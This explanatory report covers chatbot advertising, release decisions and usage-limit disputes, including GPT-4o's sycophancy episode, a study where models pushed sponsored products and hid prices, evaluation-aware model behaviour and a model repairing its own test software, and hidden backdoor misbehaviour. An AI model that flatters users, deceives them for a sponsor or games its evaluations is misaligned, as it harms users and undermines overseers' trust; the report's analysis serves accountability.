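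These figures amount to $1 to $3 a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. A Go subscription costs $96 a year. Meta, which gets almost all its revenue from advertising, took in close to $50 per daily user in 2024. The comparison is rough, because weekly users include many who visit rarely and some who see no ads. But it suggests how much OpenAI might gain by showing more ads, using more personal data or allowing ads on more subjects.

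Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned on the day the test began and explained her decision in the *New York Times*. She did not consider advertising wrong in itself. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that the revenue would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules later, as she believed had happened at Facebook. People had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no other agenda.

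OpenAI's answer to this argument is its published principles, which put trust before revenue. Hitzig was asking what would hold the company to them. In March, OpenAI added that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. It did not publish the figures, and the result covers only the first seven weeks. The result also could not have settled Hitzig's question, because Hitzig had predicted that the company would behave well at first.

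The argument for ads deserves more weight than critics sometimes give it. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026), Friar says that OpenAI's mission is not only for people "who can pay". In the study of American card payments discussed earlier, only about 3% of consumers paid for any of four AI services, so somebody has to cover the cost of serving everyone else. Without ads, the free plan would probably have tighter limits or a weaker model, which would be hardest on people for whom $8 a month is a lot of money.

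Hitzig proposed other ways to fund access or to control the ads. Businesses that use AI to replace expensive labour could pay a surcharge that subsidises free use. A company that does carry ads could give an independent body binding power over how it uses conversations, or put the data under the control of a trust or cooperative that acts for users. One company would find a surcharge hard to impose because its business customers can go to a rival. An oversight body would constrain OpenAI little if the company intended to keep its principles anyway.

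### Meta's and Anthropic's choices

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and ads they saw on its other services, such as Facebook and Instagram, so someone who chatted about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation for ads. The change took effect on 16 December, but at first it did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, users could adjust their ad preferences, but the only way to keep their chats out of the system was not to use Meta AI. Because Meta already had a very large advertising business, it could earn money from the chats without showing ads beside them.

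In *Claude is a space to think*, published on 4 February 2026, Anthropic committed to keeping Claude free of ads, sponsored links and paid product placements. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. A model without ads would explore the possible causes, but ad funding would also create a reason to look for something to sell.

Anthropic promoted the commitment around the Super Bowl with television ads in which chatbots interrupted personal advice to pitch products. Altman called the campaign dishonest, and he had a point, since OpenAI had promised not to put ads in its answers.

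The commitment also suits Anthropic's business. The company earns most of its revenue from businesses that pay for what they use, so it gives up much less by refusing ads than OpenAI would, and it gains a selling point. That does not make the promise insincere, but Anthropic has not yet faced much pressure to break it. The company also left room to change its mind, saying it would explain why if it ever needed to revisit the decision. A Claude user who sees no ads may still be supplying training data through a setting that was on by default.

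| | OpenAI | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ads appear | Below answers on the free and Go plans | In Facebook, Instagram and other services | Nowhere in Claude |
| Conversations used to choose them | The current chat, and past chats if personalisation is on | Chats with Meta AI, except in some regions | None |
| How a user can avoid this | Accept fewer messages or buy a more expensive plan | Stop using Meta AI | No action needed |

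### Whether models would favour a sponsor

OpenAI's promise of independent answers matters because models will readily promote a sponsor if instructed to. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in situations where the company's interest in a sponsored product conflicted with the user's interest. Most of the models favored the company in many of these situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative in 83% of cases. When the user was already trying to buy something else, GPT-5.1 brought up sponsored options in 94% of cases. Qwen 3 Next hid prices in 24% of cases where they made the sponsor look bad.

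These results come from a test that gave older models a sponsor to serve, so they do not describe the ads in ChatGPT. They are more relevant to a shop or travel agency that builds its own assistant and tells the model which brands to push.

Users might not notice ads in a chatbot's answers. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot that, for some of them, inserted personalised product placements into its answers. Participants had trouble detecting the ads and even preferred the answers that contained hidden ones. A developer that added sponsored content without telling users could therefore see its satisfaction scores hold steady or rise.

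Outsiders can check fairly cheaply whether an AI model favours advertisers in its answers. A tester could put the same shopping questions to accounts with and without ads and count how often the answers name a sponsor. If a brand normally appears in 20% of answers, about 1,100 answers from each group would usually be enough to detect a rise to 25%. This test would miss any favouritism trained into the model, because both groups would get it. To find that, the tester would have to compare answers before and after the brand began to advertise.

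### The commitments to the UK regulator

In October 2026, the ICO announced that ten developers had changed how they handle personal data or had committed to do so. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The regulator had chosen eleven companies for supervision, based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The eleventh was xAI, the maker of Grok. The ICO paused its work with xAI after opening a formal investigation.

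The ICO wants each developer to identify a lawful basis for training on personal data, explain what it does with that data, let people exercise their rights and show that its safeguards materially reduce risk. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples of how companies responded. Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for people who have no account but whose data it holds, to explain why it uses personal data at each stage of building a model. Apple promised to add details about its purposes, safety measures and filters to its privacy documents.

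These changes will help people who read privacy policies, and they give the ICO something specific to check. But neither example changes a default setting or a retention period, which affect far more people. The ICO acknowledged that current training methods make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law, and has raised the problem with the government. It is monitoring whether the ten companies follow through, and has named the growing personalisation of consumer chatbots as another priority.

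## Deciding on releases when growth targets conflict with safety tests

A person who opens a personal account gets whichever version of the model the developer released most recently. Developers update these models often, sometimes without changing the name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in its first year. Before each update, OpenAI had to decide whether the new version was fit for hundreds of millions of people. The growth targets that push a company towards advertising also affect that decision.

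### How a growth target gets into the decision

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them that OpenAI hired a company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered, because they had judged their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

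Return rate is a sensible measure because people seldom return to a useless product. But it doesn't show whether they come back for correct answers or for flattery, so a developer that releases whichever version has the highest return rate will sometimes choose the one that flatters users most.

When deciding whether to release a new version, the developer uses an A/B test to see how it affects the growth metric. The test gives the new version to a small random group of users and compares them with a group still using the old one. Within days, the product team has a result it can measure directly against its target. By then, the safety staff may have only an impression or an unfinished test.

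A launch date worsens the imbalance between growth targets and safety tests. A company that wants to release before a rival may treat an unfinished test as if it had found no problems. Some safety frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a similar model without them. The release decision then depends largely on who can stop the launch and what evidence that person needs.

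### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one such decision in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Training was part of the cause. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, the developer's systems score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI calls each source of scores a reward signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal,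 which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

| Check | Result | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | Supported it |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users | Among the best of the candidate versions | Could have blocked it |
| A/B test | Users liked the new version | Decided it |
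| Hands-on testing by experts | The model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI overruled the doubts |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process | None |

OpenAI considered holding back an update because its testers had subjective doubts, even though the test results were good. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

Users complained almost at once. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

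OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Anyone who read only that account would have concluded that the engineers had made a technical mistake. Three days later, OpenAI disclosed the most important part, that testers had expressed doubts and it had gone ahead with the release anyway. Companies rarely publish such an admission, and it deserves credit.

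In the second account, OpenAI also committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgment. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

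The first of these rules matters most because it covers the situation in which OpenAI had gone wrong. However, OpenAI did not say who would make the decision or whether an executive could overrule an objection. Outsiders can therefore tell whether OpenAI publishes better release notes, but not whether a tester's doubts have ever stopped a launch.

### What later reporting added

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the rate at which users returned had played a part in OpenAI's decision to release an update known internally as HH. According to four employees, people in the A/B test preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH was too inclined to prolong conversations and praised users excessively. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

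In its own account, OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but it explained the launch by saying that users had liked the model. This is compatible with the reporting, which shows that the product team also judged its success by the metric that favoured launching.

OpenAI could have had a sycophancy test in time, since its Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The withdrawal was also only partial. OpenAI went back to its March version, which Sam Altman also considered too sycophantic, because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

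In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusions. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and it kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026. In this case, the pressure to keep a less safe model came from users.

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and watches whether they return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

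A 5% goal doesn't prove that OpenAI weakened any safeguard to reach it, but the company had reason to doubt that more use is always good for people. In research with OpenAI, MIT Media Lab found that longer daily use correlated with worse outcomes, though this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. Even so, a company that rewards teams for raising daily use should check whether its heaviest users are getting better or worse.

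### Why A/B tests favour growth

The tests would favour growth even if everyone at the company cared equally about safety. Suppose a new version raises the share of users who return each week from 50% to 51%. It also raises the rate of a serious harm, such as a mental health crisis that the model makes worse, from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 users. The number of users needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

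where *p*₁ is the rate with the old version and *p*₂ the rate with the new one. The figure 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that a comparison of two identical versions gives a false alarm one time in 20. The figure 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that the test detects a real difference of this size four times in five.

| Outcome | Old version | New version | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
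| Returning each week | 50% | 51% | About 39,000 |
| Serious harm | 1 per 10,000 | 1.5 per 10,000 | About 784,000 |

Detecting the rise in harm takes 20 times as many users as detecting the rise in the return rate, even though the harm has grown by half and the return rate by only a fiftieth. With 39,000 users in each group, the developer would expect about four cases of harm under the old version and six under the new one. Chance alone often produces a gap that size, so the test would detect the rise only about one time in ten. If the developer then released the new version to 500 million people, the number who used ChatGPT weekly in April 2025, about 25,000 more of them would suffer the harm.

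A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence of safety. Even if the developer counted four cases in each group, the true rate under the new version could be more than twice the old rate.

OpenAI had enough users for a larger test, since two groups of 784,000 would have been about 0.3% of its weekly users. Counting the cases would have been harder. People who are losing touch with reality do not report it, so a person or program has to examine their conversations, which privacy commitments limit. In spring 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching chats for signs of self-harm or distress. Some harms also take months to develop, while an A/B test may last only days. A test this large would also harm about 39 extra people before the developer had its answer.

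Measuring the behaviour that leads to the harm is much easier than measuring the harm itself. Suppose the old version endorses a user's obviously bad plan in 10% of test conversations and the new one does so in 15%. The developer can detect that difference with about 680 conversations per version, without involving any users. OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test was therefore a bigger gap than the small size of its A/B test. But a developer can write such tests only for problems somebody has thought of, so it still needs experienced testers who notice when something feels off.

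Release rules can correct for this imbalance:

- Before the A/B test, write down which results would stop the launch, so that a good return rate cannot outweigh them later.
- Require evidence that harm has not risen by more than a stated amount, and do not accept "no significant difference" as a pass.
- Let a tester's objection delay the launch for a fixed period, such as two weeks, while colleagues build a test for the suspected problem.
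- Release in stages, and keep some users on the old version for several months so that slow harms can show up.

If OpenAI had delayed its April 2025 release by two weeks, it would have lost at most two weeks of slightly higher usage and might have avoided withdrawing the release publicly.

### The lawsuits

Families suing OpenAI argue that the problems with GPT-4o began long before the April update. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update.

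In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI loosened its rules to keep people talking. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI replaced that rule in May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, with an instruction to let users feel heard and not to end the conversation. In February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. As TIME (2025) reported, the amended complaint accuses OpenAI of intentional misconduct, so the family must prove that the company knew of the risks and disregarded them.

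How OpenAI's rules changed is easier to establish than why. A flat refusal can leave a person in distress with nobody to talk to, so a developer might have good reasons to stop requiring one. Internal messages from the time could show whether OpenAI's staff discussed users' welfare, usage figures or both.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. These claims are relevant to what caused his death, but they do not show that the safeguards worked, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that the safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

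Seven more suits followed in November 2025, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025). California's courts have since brought many of the cases together in San Francisco as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (Tech Justice Law Project, *Case Update*). In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

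By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt the company from the stricter standards of product liability. If the families win on this point, they can argue that a design that puts engagement first is a defect, like a faulty brake.

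State governments are suing OpenAI too. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight mainly accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. They also allege that it did not fulfil its pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. If the states win, breaking even a loosely worded public pledge could become expensive for AI developers.

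### How long testers get

The Raine family also alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's original launch. They accuse Altman of compromising safety testing by bringing the date forward to compete with Google (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

Earlier press reports support part of this. In July 2024, employees told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI had squeezed tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had only days to test newer models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

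OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. This is a fair point for tests that consist of thousands of fixed questions, but it is less convincing when testers must discover what a new model can do, which takes repeated attempts and some luck.

Other companies have also given outsiders little time. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report that accompanies the model) that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had received its first test version on 24 January, twelve days before the release. Apollo found no serious misalignment in its early tests, but the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further work. Anthropic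 released the model without a formal assessment from Apollo.

In the same document, Anthropic acknowledged that its staff had used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that evaluated it, partly because they were short of time. A model could in principle have altered that software to hide a dangerous ability. Anthropic did not think this had happened, but the admission shows that time pressure can make a test less reliable even when the test is not shortened.

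A reader of a system card should therefore check not only the number of days but also whether outside testers had the final version, could read the model's reasoning, and had time to follow up on anything odd. A developer could make this easy by publishing each evaluator's dates of access and stating whether any had asked for more time.

### Meta's chatbot rules for minors

Meta's own rules permitted its chatbots to behave harmfully, so more testing would not have helped. In August 2025, Reuters published details of an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the chatbots were allowed to do. They could engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations, although they could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. A chatbot that flirted with a 14-year-old could therefore have passed a test based on these rules. Meta's legal, policy and engineering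 staff had approved the document, as had its chief ethicist.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but called the examples erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Reuters also reported, citing two people, that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on that. His staff would have inferred from the remark that he minded too much restriction more than too little, though it doesn't prove that he knew of the rules for children.

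Two weeks after the report, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or have romantic conversations with them. In October, it announced parental controls and said its AI would follow standards similar to those for PG-13 films. In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version, though they could still use its general assistant.

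By then Meta was under pressure from senators, regulators and a lawsuit by New Mexico, so the changes are weak evidence of what it would have done unprompted. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rules. If Meta had published its original rules too, it might have prevented the problem, because a parent who found such a sentence would have objected long before a journalist obtained a copy.

### A release that a developer held back

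Developers do sometimes postpone a release. In July 2025, Altman delayed a downloadable model, saying OpenAI needed more time for safety tests, and the company released it in August. The case for waiting was strong because OpenAI could not withdraw the model once people had copies, as it had withdrawn the GPT-4o update.

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, by giving access only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. It said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with the same model could find them too, so Anthropic restricted access to let these organisations repair important software first. The programme, called Project Glasswing, offered up to $100 million in free usage. According to the system card, Anthropic's safety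 framework had not required the restriction.

Sceptics saw a commercial motive. A model described as too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of attention, and Anthropic was preparing to offer shares to the public. Mythos Preview was also expensive to run and computing power was scarce, so the company might have struggled to serve everyone anyway. Once its partners had used up their credits, they would pay five times the price of Opus 4.6.

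Other critics doubted that the model was so unusual. AISLE, a security company, gave small, freely available models short passages of code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and they detected many of them. But spotting a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding that passage among millions of lines. The UK's AI Security Institute provided better evidence in April, when Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

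Nine weeks later, Anthropic sold Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, to everyone but restricted access to Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, so they should cost about the same to run. A shortage of computing power could therefore explain the delay in April, but concern about misuse better explains why Anthropic treated the two differently in June.

The restriction probably improved Anthropic's reputation with the large companies it most wanted as customers, so caution hurt its business less than it would have if it were selling a consumer product. A week after the announcement, OpenAI released a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and also limited it to vetted users, so Anthropic's main rival was not selling a similar tool to anyone who could pay while Anthropic held back.

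## Negotiating usage limits with governments, partners and investors

Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from most customers by not selling it to them. Once a developer has sold a model, it has to rely on usage limits, the rules in its terms that forbid some uses. A bank paying $20 million a year that dislikes a limit can at most take its business elsewhere. A government can also use its legal powers against the developer's other business. Investors can withhold the next round of capital, and cloud companies supply the computers the developer runs everything on.

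### The contract and its two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of what followed, and most of the facts in it are undisputed.

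The department used Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, under looser rules than commercial customers get. It could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically. It could not see the department's prompts or the risk scores that software in Claude Gov assigned to them, and it could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it. The limits therefore depended on the department keeping to its contract. This caused no trouble for about two years, and the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

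In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It objected to mass surveillance because it believed existing law did not account for AI. For example, an agency can buy location records and browsing histories from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine them into profiles of millions of people. Its objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them. Better models would weaken that objection but strengthen the one about surveillance, because they would make the profiles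 cheaper and more accurate.

### The ultimatum and the refusal

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Judge Lin later noted that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to it.

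Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei wrote that the company accepted the department's right to make military decisions but could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. Anthropic loosened its safety framework the same week, so the refusal shows how firmly it held these two limits but is weak evidence of how firmly it held its other commitments.

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which hold defence contracts and supply its computing power.

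The designation's legal effect was narrower than the ban Hegseth announced. Anthropic said in a statement that he had no authority to impose such a broad ban. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the formal letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. The government's lawyers largely conceded this in court, saying that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

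Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next day, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On 2 March, Michael had written in a memo that Anthropic was an unacceptable national security threat.

### Who should decide which uses are acceptable

The government argues that such decisions belong to people whom voters can hold to account. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but Amodei is not elected. In a statement from the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that it could not expect to become part of military systems and also keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

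Officers planning an operation also need to know that their software will work. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but an officer could reasonably understand this as a requirement to call the company during a battle.

Anthropic replied that it was describing what its product could not safely do, and that it had never objected to a particular operation. Michael complained in his memo that an executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, but Amodei had already confirmed to the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

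The word "veto" therefore fits only while the department cannot replace Claude. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so any veto would have lasted about that long. It had also worked under both limits since 2024, so it was asking for a right it had never had.

"Lawful" is also a weaker safeguard for secret programmes than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned of this in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the collection. Congress then ended the programme. Consistent with the government's argument, the accountable authorities did correct the mistake, but they took more than a decade.

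The accountability argument is strong against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations, but much weaker against one that names two prohibited uses before signing and offers to leave if the customer disagrees. The argument justifies buying from someone else, which Judge Lin agreed the department was free to do, but not punishing the company that declined.

### Two courts, two rulings

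Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. A 2010 law, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, and cases under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
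|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First decision | Blocked the government's actions on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 2–1, 25 September |
| Finding on motive | The government punished public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
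| Effect | Set the Section 3252 designation aside | Left the 2018-law designation in force |

In California, the government first suggested that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. It dropped this claim when the evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to models it had delivered. It then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version.

Tests cannot completely rule this out, because a developer could train a model to misbehave only in rare circumstances. But any developer could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. The department's remaining reason was its distrust of Anthropic, which Judge Lin found rested mainly on the company's public criticism. She ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

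The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same events. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the 2018 law's definition of the risk to include any person manipulating a product to deny its function. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the department will need new versions. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

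The court also deferred heavily to the government, saying that the president and the defence secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated different threats.

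The majority had the easier textual argument, because the 2018 law does not use the word "adversary". But under its reading, the government could designate almost any developer after a disagreement over terms, since every developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

Judge Lin's account of the motive explains more of the evidence. An official who feared sabotage would hardly have been close to signing a new contract the day after the designation. News reports also indicated that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

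On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take up the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and the military and its contractors cannot use Claude in the department's systems.

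### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. It claimed to have the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Three different kinds of protection can stand behind such a claim:

- A written limit forbids a use even if the law allows it.
- A reference to existing law forbids only what is already illegal, although it may let the developer end the contract over a violation.
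- A technical control blocks or detects a use, whatever the contract permits.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes the main clauses. The general rule allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had refused.

Under the weapons clause, the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause cites the department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban autonomous weapons. It therefore forbids nothing where existing law, regulation and policy do not require human control. The clause on high-stakes decisions works the same way.

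The original surveillance clause in OpenAI's Pentagon contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with laws it listed. Critics feared it still allowed mass surveillance. Altman admitted the announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) reports that he approached Michael to rework the contract, which the two sides had not yet formally signed.

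The wording added on 2 March is much closer to a written limit. It forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data the government has bought. That covers the data-broker example, which the law may allow. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for an agency to collect information about Americans while watching somebody else. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service.

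OpenAI states that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published clauses only partly support this. The weapons directive is dated, but the phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy" is not, and citing a statute by the year Congress passed it does not normally exclude later amendments.

OpenAI has technical controls for enforcing its limits, which Anthropic lacked. The models run only in the cloud, behind classifiers that OpenAI operates and can update, and OpenAI staff with security clearances assist the department. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. That is probably true of a drone that must work without a radio link, but a cloud model could still choose targets and send them to a weapon with a radio link. Classifiers have limits too, because a request to match names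 with addresses looks much the same whether the names belong to foreign suspects or American protesters.

OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one, including Anthropic's. The agreement did have stronger technical controls, but its written limit on weapons was weaker. Those controls are also hard to reconcile with the government's case against Anthropic, because a company that runs its own safety software in the cloud can interrupt the department's work more easily than one that hands over a finished model. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, OpenAI's good intentions would not be a defence either.

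### What Google and xAI agreed to

Google and xAI have published less, so their terms are known mainly from press reports. In February 2026, Axios reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for running its model Grok on classified systems. No separate limits on surveillance or weapons became public.

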